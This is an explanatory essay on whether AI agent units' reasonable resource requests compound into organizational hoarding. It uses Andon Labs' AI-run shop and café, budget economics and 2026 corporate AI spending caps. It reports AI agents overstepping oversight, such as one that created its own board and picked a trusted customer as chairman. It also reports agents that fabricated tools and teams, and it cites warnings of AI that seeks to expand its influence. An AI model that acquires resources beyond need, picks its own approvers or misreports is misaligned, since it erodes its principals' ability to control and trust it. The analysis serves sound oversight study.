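# Do reasonable resource requests by AI units add up to organizational hoarding?

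## How AI units ask for resources, and what counts as hoarding

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps. At each step, the model takes in its situation, picks an action such as sending an email or placing an order, and receives the result. Companies now run these agents in groups, where some agents do the work and others direct them. A group has to divide up money and computing power, and the obvious way is to do what human firms do, where whoever needs something asks for it and someone higher up decides.

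One view is that requests can each be easy to defend and still add up to far more than the organization needs, even though no agent intends it. The other view is that this cannot happen as long as a human at the top still has to approve.

Here, a unit is an AI agent, or a team of agents that runs as one, that does work and asks for resources. It uses compute, which is time on the processors that run the model. Companies that rent a model usually pay for compute by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and they pay for both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. A unit also spends money on goods and services, uses storage for files, and may start other agents to do part of its work. These agents are an unusual resource by human standards because each is also a new unit with its own requests.

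When a unit runs low on a resource, or expects to, it submits a request stating what it wants, how much and why. The request goes to a manager agent, an AI agent with authority to approve requests from the units below it. The manager agent can grant the request, reduce it, refuse it, or pass it up if the amount exceeds what it may approve alone. The principal, at the top, is the person or group of people whose approval is formally final. A granted amount becomes part of the unit's allocation, and the unit's next request starts from that new total. The approver of a request is whoever decides on it, which may be an AI agent for a small request and a person for a large one.

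### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that studies AI safety by putting agents in charge of real businesses, opened a shop in that city and a café in Stockholm in April 2026. In each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, a lead agent acts as a mechanical chief executive over sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. (Andon had already tried an AI chief executive in the vending business it runs at the AI company Anthropic.)

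Luna, the lead agent at the shop Andon Market, runs on Anthropic's model Claude. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna started with $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. Andon signed the lease itself, so the largest commitment did not go through Luna. Three years of rent come to $270,000 at the $7,500 a month given in Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

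Most of Luna's own spending involves no request either. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, lists a week's orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards, along with art consignment deals and staff schedule changes, and states that no human approved them first. According to Luna's answers in a phone interview, Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, big capital expenditures, changes in store hours and policy shifts need sign-off from "the board", a few people at Andon. Luna neither buys its compute nor seeks the board's approval for it. Andon supplies it, and by the same account Luna has only a partial view of the system it runs on.

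Luna, at least, never has to justify its compute costs to anyone, and compute is a large expense to leave outside the request process. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a local reporter who found in September that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and that revenue lagged far behind token costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café logs fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days its token costs match or exceed its revenue.

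Much of this description comes from Luna, and language models make things up. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers the vending machines that preceded the shops, records one agent that invented a purchasing tool and another that invented a pricing team and gave four names for it. But human reporting supports the outline. Stan writes that when Luna recommended dismissing a worker in August 2026, people at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

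Accounts of the human role differ. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", while the reporter quoted by Slashdot thought that humans had to rubber-stamp every decision. Both probably overstate. More likely, humans decide on large or risky matters, and nobody reviews small, frequent ones in advance. Andon seems to have wanted this arrangement, since Luna recounted in the Sherwood News interview that a board member had rebuked it early on for deferring too much. This matters for hoarding because small, frequent requests could add up without anyone tracking the total.

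### Need, buffer, padding and baseline

Suppose a unit that tests software has an allocation of 120 processor-hours a week. This is its baseline, the current allocation against which an approver judges the next request. The unit expects to use 110 hours next week, but one long test might crash and have to start over, so it asks for 140. Its buffer, the amount it requests above expected use to protect against a bad outcome, is 30 hours.

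Now suppose someone could see all the organization's work and how the week would turn out. The long test does not crash, and ten of the 110 hours would go to checks of little value when another unit has a better use for them. The organization would then give this unit 100 hours. That is the unit's need, defined as what it would use if the organization allocated its resources with full information. The request exceeds need by 40 hours, and this excess is called padding. The term implies no blame, since it covers any excess of a request over need, deliberate or not. Of the 40 hours, 30 came from prudence and ten from ignorance of what other units were doing.

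| Quantity | Processor-hours a week |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 120 |
| Expected use | 110 |
| Request | 140 |
| Buffer (request minus expected use) | 30 |
| Need | 100 |
| Padding (request minus need) | 40 |

An approver who compares the request with the baseline sees a rise of 20 hours, about 17 percent. The form doesn't show the 40 hours of padding, and the unit could not have reported them because its need was not yet known. If the test had crashed, the unit would have needed 130 hours and the padding would have been only ten. One quiet week is therefore weak evidence that a buffer was too large, and the excess has to persist to establish that.

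A unit can pad a request without hoarding. Hoarding begins after the grant, when a unit keeps resources that it doesn't need and that others could use or the organization need not have bought. If the unit receives its 140 hours and releases the surplus in time for others to run their jobs, it has only padded its request. If it keeps the surplus while another unit waits, or while the organization rents more processors, it is hoarding, whatever its motives. Twenty units in the same position would hold 800 surplus hours a week, enough to cover the whole need of eight more.

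Nobody observes need directly, and past use is a poor measure of it. Two examples come from *Vending-Bench*, a 2026 talk by Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson. Andon also runs radio stations with AI managers, and Petersson's chart of one station's cash shows it spending money soon after earning it, much of it on new songs. A unit that spends whatever it gets will never show a surplus, even if it gets more than it needs. At the café, where Andon had by then replaced Google's Gemini model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the team asked the agent to justify the opening hours. It concluded that the current hours were best because the data showed no sales outside them, although the café had never been open at other times. Similarly, if a unit has never had more than 120 hours, nobody can tell from its logs what it would have done with 150.

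### What to keep apart from hoarding

A rising total is weak evidence of hoarding by itself. A shop that opens a second branch needs more stock and tokens, and an organization with perfect information would provide them. The agents in the Andon Labs report often tried to enter new markets and win more customers, which the company judged consistent with ordinary business growth.

Units can also waste resources by using them up, which leaves no stockpile to reclaim. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, Andon's founders recall waking up to find that two agents in the vending business had exchanged messages all night, using tokens on strings of emojis. They also say the café's agent bought a large quantity of tomatoes two weeks before the opening, and all of them rotted. Better allocation might have prevented these losses.

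The café's napkins are a harder case. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's description of a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed the agent's stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine liters of coconut milk. The café had more of these than it needed and did not have to buy them, so they are a hoard by the definition above. Hanna Petersson, of Andon's technical staff, suspected that the cause was the agent's limited context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, relays the explanation that when old orders drop out of the window, the agent loses all trace of them. If that is right, a single agent can produce on a small scale what the first view expects from many, because each order makes sense to a buyer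 who doesn't know about the others. The café had by then spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, though some of that went to setup costs.

Seizure, in which a unit takes resources without asking, is a separate problem. The remedy is better security, since there was no request to review. Andon Labs saw no seizures in 2025. In one deployment, two operations agents worked under a CEO agent for months, and the company found no case in which either tried to overrule or sidestep a CEO decision. Spending under a standing permission is not seizure. Andon's founders say in the Latent Space interview that they gave their office agent, Bengt, no spending limit, so it had no need to ask. One incident in the 2025 report comes closer to seizure: an agent created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. An agent that picks its own approver has not yet taken any resources,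 but the approvals it then receives are a very weak check on it.

### When a request is individually reasonable

A request is individually reasonable if a fair reviewer who saw only that request and its stated reason would approve it. This test deliberately excludes what other units have requested, what the same unit requested last month, and how much of its last grant that unit used.

Many requests fail even this test. One of Andon's vending agents drafted an email to MIT about licensing new language-processing algorithms after a customer claimed to have a million dollars to spend on them. According to the Andon Labs report, a human reviewer stopped the email. The reviewer didn't need to know about any other request to do so.

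Bottled water is the opposite case. According to the Sherwood News interview, Luna kept reordering it for the shop until Leah Stamm, who handles some of the approvals at Andon, asked for a reason. The shop could give away tap water, and Luna canceled the recurring order. A reviewer looking at a single reorder would have seen a cheap product and an empty shelf and approved it, but Stamm looked at the pattern of orders. Defenders of human approval can fairly point out that she caught the problem, though critics can answer that she did so only after repeated orders had gone through, and that she had only one shop to oversee.

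An individually reasonable request may not be honest, because a false reason can also pass the reviewer's test. The disputed claim is that an organization can end up hoarding even when its units give true reasons, approvers judge each request fairly, and a principal keeps the power to refuse any of them.

No direct test of that claim in a large AI-run organization is known. Andon's businesses cannot provide one because each has only a handful of agents and a single fund, which has been shrinking. A proper test would need many units that draw on a common pool, a record of every request and its reason, an estimate of need made independently of the units, and an approver with real power to refuse. The experimenter would then compare the total granted with the total needed, over enough rounds for small excesses to build up. Andon already has a method that could be used for part of this test.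 In his talk, Petersson described copying a business's accumulated history into a simulation and replaying one decision 25 times for each of several models. Andon used this method to see which models would play a song with Nazi associations on the radio, and a budget request could be tested the same way. For now, the evidence has to come from human organizations, economic theory and small trials with AI agents. Each of these differs from a large AI-run organization in ways that could lead to overestimating or underestimating hoarding.

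## The case that reasonable requests add up to hoarding

In its strongest form, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A unit cannot know exactly what it will need, and running short costs more than having some left over, so it asks for somewhat more than it expects to use.
2. An approver who looks at one such request at a time sees a small excess and a good reason, and either grants the amount or rounds it up.
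3. The grant becomes the unit's baseline. Later requests raise the baseline, and almost nothing lowers it.
4. The unit keeps its surplus at the organization's expense.
5. Nobody with the power to refuse compares the total allocated with the total needed.

Conclusion: the organization comes to hold far more than it needs, although each request was reasonable and no unit intended the result.

Prudence is enough to explain the extra in each request, even if no unit is greedy or deceptive. Suppose being short an hour of processor time does the organization four times as much harm as having an hour to spare, because a missed deadline is worse than an idle processor. A unit acting only in the organization's interest should then hold enough hours to meet its needs in four weeks out of five, which is more than it will use in a typical week.

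The best-known theory of oversized budgets depends on motive. In 1971 the economist William Niskanen modeled a government bureau whose head wants the largest possible budget, because salary and prestige tend to rise with it. The head can make take-it-or-leave-it proposals to a legislature that doesn't know the bureau's true costs. In this model, the problem would go away if the head stopped wanting a large budget. But modest and honest AI units would still be unsure how many resources their work will need, and their approvers would still see one request at a time. If those two conditions are enough to cause hoarding, an organization can't solve the problem just by choosing better-behaved models.

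### Small decisions and a lost railway

The idea that sensible small choices can produce a large outcome nobody wanted goes back at least to the economist Alfred Kahn's *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), which used a railway as its example. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the passenger line to Ithaca, New York, was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway closed the line in May 1959 because it didn't earn enough, to the dismay of the commuters who had been avoiding it. They had each decided about one trip at a time, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted to keep the line.

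Kahn concluded more generally that if a hundred customers each choose some option, and the market responds with one large change, the same customers might not have voted for that change. In the passage that Futility Closet quotes, he describes the consumer as a victim of "the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty."

The same test works for an organization of AI units. Someone could show the principal the whole year's allocation as a single request, alongside an estimate of the total need. If the principal would refuse that request despite having approved every part of it, the small approvals have added up to a total that the principal never agreed to.

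Ithaca differs from a budget in important ways. The town lost something people valued, whereas a hoarding organization ends up with too much. The travelers also had no approver who could refuse a trip. The railway company did make one large decision, but it relied on ticket revenue, which was only the sum of the travelers' small decisions. A principal who sets next year's total by looking at this year's grants decides in much the same way.

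### The fiscal commons

Kahn's travelers paid for their own tickets, but people who spend from a shared fund have a further reason to take too much. The standard model of this is Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen's *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (1981), which covers pork-barrel projects, such as a bridge that helps one electoral district while taxpayers everywhere pay for it. The model assumes a norm of universalism, under which every district gets its projects. As the political scientist Juha Ylisalo explains in *The fiscal commons*, each legislator counts only their own district's share of the cost, so the legislature builds too much.

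The reasoning carries over to processor-hours. Let b(x) be the benefit that a unit's work gains from x hours, and c(x) what those hours cost the organization. Each further hour is worth less than the one before. The organization does best when the last hour brings in exactly what it costs:

b′(x) = c′(x)

Here b′ and c′ are the marginal benefit and marginal cost, meaning the benefit and cost of one more hour. Now let n units split every bill equally. A unit gets the full benefit of its own hours but pays only 1/n of their cost. It also pays 1/n of everyone else's hours, but it can't change those by asking for less. So it maximizes b(x) − c(x)/n, and stops asking when:

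b′(x) = c′(x)/n

Suppose an hour costs $1, and its value to the unit starts at $2 and falls by one cent with each additional hour. The organization would want each unit to have 100 hours. The table shows how many hours a unit asks for, and the net benefit per unit when every unit asks for that many.

| Units splitting the bill | Hours each unit asks for | Value of the last hour | Net benefit per unit |
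|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| 2 | 150 | $0.50 | $37.50 |
| 20 | 195 | $0.05 | $4.88 |

With twenty units, overspending wastes about nine-tenths of the value the hours could have produced. Every unit would gain if they all stopped at 100 hours. But a unit that cut back alone would lose nearly $50 of benefit and save only $4.75, so none has a reason to go first. In economics, the law of 1/n is the prediction that waste grows with the number of claimants.

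Evidence from governments partly supports this case. Jürgen von Hagen's *Political Economy of Fiscal Institutions* (2005) cites research confirming that excessive spending and deficits increase with the number of politicians drawing on the same tax fund. Berry's *Piling on* (2008) argues similarly that when several layers of local government in the United States tax the same people, they together run larger budgets than a single government would. This could matter for units that start other agents, since each new agent is another claimant on the fund, though a manager agent adds a claimant only if it also spends.

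But Crowley (2019) reports in *The Law of 1/n Revisited* that the many tests of the law have given mixed results. Crowley's own model includes the cost of assembling a spending bill and predicts that spending doesn't rise linearly with the number of districts. Higher spending also isn't necessarily waste. Ylisalo points out that an interest with no access to the fund may receive too little. If spending rises after more parties join, some of the increase may go to needs that had been unmet. The same could happen when an organization adds AI units.

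### Does an AI unit bear any cost?

In the model, spenders feel some share of the cost. Legislators feel a small share through the taxes their voters pay. An AI unit pays no taxes and owns no part of the organization, so it bears none of the cost unless someone arranges for it to.

So for AI units it makes sense to replace 1/n with a weight s, which measures how much the organization's costs count in the unit's decisions:

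b′(x) = s · c′(x)

If s is zero, the unit asks for hours until another hour would be worthless to it, which in the example means 200. Luna, Andon's shop manager, seems close to this position with its compute, which it gets free. If s is one, the unit asks for 100 hours, as the organization would want. An organization can raise s by charging a unit's use against a result the unit is supposed to maximize. Luna's candle orders work this way because they reduce the profit Andon told it to make. The organization can also instruct or train its units to treat shared money as scarce, but it shouldn't assume that telling them to be thrifty works as well as charging them.

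The number of units therefore matters in the way the law of 1/n predicts only if the organization splits the bill among them and the units respond to their share. Otherwise s depends on accounting and training, and each of a thousand units charged in full for its own requests would ask for less than a single unit charged nothing.

Even when s is one, so that a unit pays the full cost of its hours, the unit will still want a buffer if a shortage would do serious damage, and it still won't know what the other units are doing. Kahn's reasoning is therefore a firmer basis for the argument than the fiscal commons. The fiscal commons makes the excess larger when units don't pay, but the five premises can all be true even when they do.

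### Twenty units and a year of small steps

A made-up example shows how quickly small steps compound. Twenty units each need 100 processor-hours a week all year. Each unit adds a buffer of 20 percent. The request then passes through two layers of manager agents, and each layer rounds it up by 5 percent, perhaps to avoid a second request. After that, grants grow by 3 percent a quarter for four quarters, and nobody cuts any of them.

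| Step | Increase | Hours per unit | Hours for all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | – | 100.0 | 2,000 |
| Unit's buffer | 20% | 120.0 | 2,400 |
| First manager agent | 5% | 126.0 | 2,520 |
| Second manager agent | 5% | 132.3 | 2,646 |
| First quarter | 3% | 136.3 | 2,725 |
| Second quarter | 3% | 140.4 | 2,807 |
| Third quarter | 3% | 144.6 | 2,891 |
| Fourth quarter | 3% | 148.9 | 2,978 |

The result is about 149 hours per unit and 2,978 in total. That is 49 percent more than the organization needs, though no single step adds more than 20 percent. The buffers account for 400 of the 978 extra hours, the rounding for 246 and the quarterly growth for 332. Over a longer period, growth would account for most of the excess. At 3 percent a quarter, the total passes twice the need after three and a half years.

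An approver would struggle to find a step to refuse. There is a good reason for the buffer, and it is not unusual for a manager to round 120 up to 126. By the fourth quarter, the approver sees only a unit that has 144.6 hours and requests 4.3 more.

Not all of the 978 hours are avoidable. Need assumes full information, which no real organization has, so a careful organization would also hold a reserve. This shared reserve could be much smaller than the units' separate buffers combined. If bad weeks strike the units independently, they rarely strike all of them at once, and the reserve has to grow only with the square root of the number of units. A shared reserve of 20 × √20, or about 89 hours, would then run out roughly as seldom as each unit's own 20-hour buffer, while the separate buffers total 400 hours. If bad weeks tend to coincide, the shared reserve has to be larger. Adding the 89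 hours raises the baseline from 2,000 to 2,089 hours, and the organization still holds 889 hours more than that.

The percentages are assumptions, and the example establishes only that the arithmetic works with modest numbers.

### Related reasoning about AI and society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), a paper on AI risk, applies similar reasoning to entire societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work. AI could weaken both. A company may gain by handing work and decisions to AI, and one that holds back may lose to its competitors. As human labor matters less, institutions have less reason to look after people. The paper compares a state that lives on taxes from AI profits with today's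 oil states, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

As in the hoarding argument, this harm can occur without anyone scheming. Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully follows its own local goals. They conclude that aligning individual systems is not sufficient and that someone has to monitor their combined effect. They suggest tracking, among other measures, how much AI systems spend without supervision. Within an organization, a similar figure would help with the comparison that the hoarding argument assumes nobody makes.

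They do not claim that AI units will hoard or ask for more than they need, and their paper doesn't discuss budget requests inside an organization. They describe a different mechanism, in which people lose control because AI systems replace them. An organization could hoard compute while its human principal stayed firmly in charge, and a society could lose control to AI systems even if they wasted nothing. They don't treat that loss of control as inevitable and think intervention is still possible, but they expect direct limits on AI influence, such as mandatory human oversight, to serve mostly as stopgaps.

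Their survey of earlier work includes writers who do warn of something like greed. Paul Christiano wrote in 2019 that training can give rise to "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, and Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressure will tend to favor selfish AIs. The hoarding argument doesn't depend on either claim, but selection could still strengthen it. If an organization copies the units that meet their deadlines, and units with large buffers miss fewer deadlines, padding will spread even if each unit wants only to finish its work.

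### Where the argument can fail

The errors add up to an organization-wide surplus only if they lean toward asking for too much. If ten of the twenty units ask for 20 hours too many and the other ten for 20 too few, the total is still exactly 2,000 hours. Some units will be short and others will have a surplus, but the organization as a whole won't have bought too much. A manager agent that expects padding may also cut requests instead of rounding them up, and two successive cuts of just under 9 percent cancel a 20 percent buffer.

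The example also assumes that need stays constant. If the work grew by 3 percent a quarter, grants would grow at the same rate as need, and the excess would stay at the 32 percent caused by buffers and rounding. The assumption that nobody ever cuts a grant matters just as much, because a single thorough review could undo several quarters of increases.

A larger allocation doesn't always cost more. When an organization pays by the token, it pays only for what its units use, so a unit that uses 100 costs the same whether its allowance is 100 or 149. The argument applies only if the organization reserved the capacity in advance or the units spend whatever they receive, as Andon's radio station seemed to do with its earnings. Some of the extra spending may also pay for itself. Ylisalo argues that productive public spending leaves less for other purposes in the short run but can enlarge the tax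 base later. Similarly, compute that brings in more customers could increase a company's revenue.

An organization might also set a hard cap on total allocation. With a cap of 2,400 hours, the twenty units could never reach 2,978. One unit could still hoard unused hours that another is waiting for, but the organization could not keep buying more hours indefinitely.

The most disputed assumption is that nobody with the power to refuse compares the total with the need. The commons metaphor comes from pastures where any herder can add another animal without asking. Ylisalo notes that public budgets are different because a majority has to approve them. If everyone who paid could vote on each targeted project separately, most would presumably fail. Legislators could also use their power to block each other's spending, so a model should include a reason why they use it only to raise their own.

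Strong central authority seems to help. Baqir (2002), in *Districting and Government Overspending*, found that the link between districts and spending does not hold in governments that concentrate power in the executive. Von Hagen describes systems in which a finance minister sets broad budget limits and can punish ministers who exceed them. Studies from Europe, Latin America, Asia and the American states associate centralized budgeting with smaller deficits. Results on the level of spending conflict, possibly because the efficient level differs between countries and researchers can't easily correct for that. A finance minister in such a system can see the whole budget and refuse requests. The principal of an AI-run organization also has the formal power to refuse, so the hoarding argument holds only if the principal doesn't see the total, has no good estimate of need to compare it with,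 or approves the excess anyway.

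## The case that a top-level approver prevents it

A principal can control the total by setting it in advance, even without judging any request correctly. Suppose the principal in the example of twenty units expects them to need 2,000 processor-hours a week, adds a shared reserve of 89, and sets a hard cap of 2,089 that no approval can exceed. Even if the units pad their requests, the manager agents round them up, and every request comes with a good reason, the organization buys only 2,089 hours.

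To set the cap, the principal must estimate total need, which is easier to get right than twenty separate estimates. If the estimate for each unit is typically off by 20 hours and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the estimate of the total is typically off by about 89 hours, or less than 5 percent. The errors don't cancel if they have a common cause, for example if the principal bases every estimate on last year's inflated grants.

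An approver who has learned that units add about 20 percent can also divide every request by 1.2, which turns 120 hours back into 100 without anyone working out which units padded. This stops working if the units notice and ask for 144. It is also unfair to a unit that asked for exactly the 100 hours it needs, because it gets 83.

AI units should be easier to audit than people, too. Software can record every token a unit uses and every action it takes, and an auditor can rerun a decision many times, as Andon does with decisions from its businesses. One principal can read only a fraction of these logs, and they show what a unit used, which may differ from what it needed. Even so, the principal would know more about its units than most finance ministries know about the departments they fund.

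Finally, an AI unit has no salary or career that grows with its budget, and it can't resign when someone cuts that budget. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* describes researchers leaving Google for startups as the company's own AI chips, called TPUs, became harder to access. A principal who refuses an AI unit's request doesn't risk the unit leaving, though the refusal can still do harm if other work depends on the unit. The lack of a career undermines Niskanen's theory but not the hoarding argument, which requires only that units be prudent.

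### Why a strict limit can be the best policy

The economics of capital rationing suggests that a principal who knows less than the units can still be sensible to impose strict limits on them. Capital rationing means refusing to fund some projects that would more than pay for themselves, and Antle and Eppen's *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (1985) explains why a sensible firm might do it. In their model, a manager knows what a project will cost, but the firm's owner can't observe it. The manager benefits from any money left over, which economists call slack. The owner can commit in advance to a rule about what to fund.

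Suppose a job is worth $100 to the organization and will cost $30, $50, $70 or $90, each equally likely. Only the unit knows the actual cost. The principal announces a ceiling. A unit that likes slack will ask for the full ceiling whenever it can do the job for that much or less. If the job would cost more than the ceiling, it doesn't go ahead.

| Ceiling | Chance that the job goes ahead | Gain if it does | Average gain |
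|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 100% | $10 | $10.00 |
| $70 | 75% | $30 | $22.50 |
| $50 | 50% | $50 | $25.00 |
| $30 | 25% | $70 | $17.50 |

The best ceiling is $50, even though it rules out the $70 and $90 jobs, which are worth doing. With full information, the principal would fund every job at cost and gain $40 on average. The ceiling reduces that average gain by $15, with $10 lost from the excluded jobs and $5 lost to slack. A unit that needs $30 still gets $50, so rationing limits padding but doesn't remove it.

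The rule also works only if the principal sticks to it. When a unit truthfully says a job costs $70, both sides would gain from an exception. But once units expect exceptions, those with cheaper jobs will ask for $70 too.

In Harris and Raviv's *The Capital Budgeting Process* (1996), headquarters gives a division a spending limit. The division may ask for more, but doing so can trigger a costly audit of whether it needs the money. Auditing every request would cost too much, so headquarters accepts a compromise in which divisions with very productive uses for capital get too little and divisions with poor uses get too much. If logs lower the cost of auditing AI units, a principal could audit more often and come closer to the right amounts.

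Both models assume a manager who wants slack or a bigger budget. If a unit is honest and knows its costs, the principal could simply ask what they are. An honest unit that doesn't yet know its costs will still ask for a buffer, and a ceiling then helps in the same way, with the same drawback.

### Finance ministers and top-down budgets

Governments have more experience than firms with imposing a total on the people who spend it. Much of the research follows von Hagen and Harden's *Budget Processes and Commitment to Fiscal Discipline* (1995). In their model, a cabinet overspends for the same reason as units that split a bill. The cabinet can correct this by giving special power to a finance minister who cares about the whole tax burden, or by agreeing on binding targets before bargaining over details. Von Hagen had scored the budget procedures of the twelve countries then in the European Community,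 and those with stronger central control tended to run smaller deficits in the 1980s.

James Poterba's *State Responses to Fiscal Crises* (1994) measures how American states reacted to unexpected deficits around 1990. For every $100 of unexpected deficit, states with weak anti-deficit rules cut spending by about $17, and states with strict rules cut it by about $44. Stricter limits, which lawmakers had set in advance, were associated with cuts more than twice as large, but even in the strict states cuts closed less than half of the gap.

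Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because voters who dislike deficits may both demand strict rules and elect thrifty politicians. After a severe recession, for example, Sweden adopted a process in which parliament fixes total spending before dividing it up. Parliament first used it for the 1997 budget, after the deficit had already fallen from about 11 percent of GDP in 1993 to about 3 percent in 1996. The process may well have helped keep deficits low afterward, but it can't explain most of the fall.

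A laboratory experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter assigns the procedure. In *Budget Processes* (2007), Ehrhart, Gardner, von Hagen and Keser had small groups vote on two kinds of spending. Some groups voted on each item, and the total was the sum. Others voted on the total and then divided it. Voting on the total first did not reliably make it smaller. Ferejohn and Krehbiel had predicted this in 1987, reasoning that voters who foresee how the money will be divided take that into account when they choose the total.

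The experiment suggests that a top-down procedure has little effect if the same people, with the same wishes, decide at both stages. A principal who asks the units how high the cap should be may end up with much the same total as before. This doesn't refute the case for a hard cap, because the participants chose the total themselves, whereas a principal who pays for everything has a reason to choose a lower one.

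### Token caps and chip allocation in 2026

Several large companies ran into this problem with their human staff in 2026. According to American Bazaar, Uber had urged employees to use AI "as much as possible" and ranked them by how much they used. By April it had spent its AI budget for the whole year. At that average rate, it would have spent three times the budget by the end of the year. The budget may have been too low to begin with. Willison (2026) notes in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that Uber must have set it in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become.

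Uber then capped spending on each AI coding tool at $1,500 a month per employee, according to an Uber spokesperson cited in Lung (2026), *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*. The caps cover only software that works as an agent, such as Cursor or Claude Code. Employees can track their usage on a dashboard and ask for permission to go over. Some later accounts omit that the limit is per tool and give it as $1,500 per engineer. Because each tool has a separate limit, an engineer with two tools can spend $3,000 a month without asking anyone. Willison calculates that this comes to $36,000 a year, about 11 percent of the median pay package of an Uber software engineer in the United States.

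Other companies, including AT&T, Meta and Walmart, have similar limits (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). Tesla's limit took effect on July 6 (The News International, 2026, *Tesla puts $200 weekly limit on AI spending for employees*). In October, Apple cut the daily budget of some engineers from $300 to $200 (Pandey, 2026, *Apple tightens the purse strings on employee AI use*). *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026) describes plans to go as low as $25 for some teams. The consulting firm Accenture pays $29 per person a month for Claude, and the rest comes from project budgets. Accenture denies that this is a "firm limit" (quoted in Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*).

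| Company | Limit per employee | How to go over it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each coding tool | Ask for permission |
| Tesla | $200 a week | Management sign-off |
| Apple | $200 a day for some engineers; $25 planned for some teams | Approval from senior leadership, for the $25 teams |
| Accenture | $29 a month from central funds, for Claude | Charge a project, with authorization |

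The limits in the table all allow exceptions, much like Harris and Raviv's spending limit, which a division can exceed if it is willing to face questions. They also apply to each person, so the company's total still depends on how many people it employs and how many exceptions it grants. Individual limits would restrict the total much less for AI units, because a unit that can start other agents could add a new allowance with each one. Only a cap on the whole organization would guarantee a limit on the total.

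Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reported in August that Uber's total AI spending had been stable since April, although weekly requests to its agents had grown 9.4 times since February. The changes Mills lists include sending small tasks to cheaper models, limiting interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, and showing engineers the running cost as they work, but not the $1,500 cap. The cost of a session fell 52 percent from its June peak, which suggests that much of the earlier spending was avoidable.

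Defenders of top-level approval can point out that Uber's management noticed the problem and stopped the growth within months. But it acted only after the money was gone, so the annual budget had been more a forecast than a limit. Uber also didn't know how much of the spending it needed. Lung reports that its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect AI usage with useful new features for customers. The spending came from people using AI tools, some of whom were competing to use more. AI units might not compete this way, though someone could easily train or instruct them to.

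The allocation of AI chips comes closer to a hard cap, because a company that runs short can't quickly get more. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in an April interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint that he spends an hour a week allocating compute and can see how much each project and team is using. According to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, gets first claim on compute for its most advanced research, so Google Cloud, which rents computing power to customers, loses sales.

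Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* reports that a fixed compute budget has cut OpenAI's top priorities to two, a personal assistant and an agent for difficult work, and that there isn't enough compute for both. Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called dividing up the chips "pain and suffering".

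These executives can clearly refuse their own teams, but it's less clear that they would have chosen the limit they enforce. After ChatGPT launched, colleagues asked Brockman how much compute to buy, and he answered "All of it", according to a transcript on Versolexis. Pichai likewise said that AI companies would have preferred to plan for twice the supply. Google and OpenAI are therefore good evidence that someone at the top can ration a fixed total, but the chip shortage largely set that total.

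Google Search offers a neater example, though the resource is time. Its teams have budgets of between 10 and 30 milliseconds for latency, the delay before a user sees results. According to PPC Land, a team that saves three milliseconds is allowed to use 1.5 of them on new features. A similar rule could work for processor-hours. If a unit that gave up 20 hours could reclaim ten of them later, it would have a reason to report a surplus, and the organization would still gain.

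### What a yes-or-no power is worth

Skeptics of top-level approval can accept that the principal is free to refuse a request, but still object that what the unit has to make do with after a refusal may be worse for the organization than an inflated grant. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modeled this kind of choice in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an agenda setter makes a proposal that the other side can only accept or refuse, and a refusal brings a known fallback into effect.

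Suppose an approver wants a unit to have 100 hours, and the unit will have only 60 if the approver refuses. The approver considers 20 hours too many exactly as bad as 20 too few. Refusing leaves the unit 40 hours short, so any request that is at most 40 hours too high is at least as good. The approver will therefore accept anything up to 140. In general, if the approver wants i hours and a refusal leaves r, where r is no greater than i, the largest acceptable request is

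i + (i − r) = 2i − r

| Hours after a refusal | Most the unit can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 60 | 140 |
| 90 | 110 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 120 |

The power to refuse is less useful when the fallback, the allocation that remains after a refusal, is worse. The last row shows the software-testing unit from the earlier example, which has a baseline of 120 hours but needs only 100. Refusing its next request keeps it at 120, because a veto can stop an allocation from growing but reducing one requires some other power.

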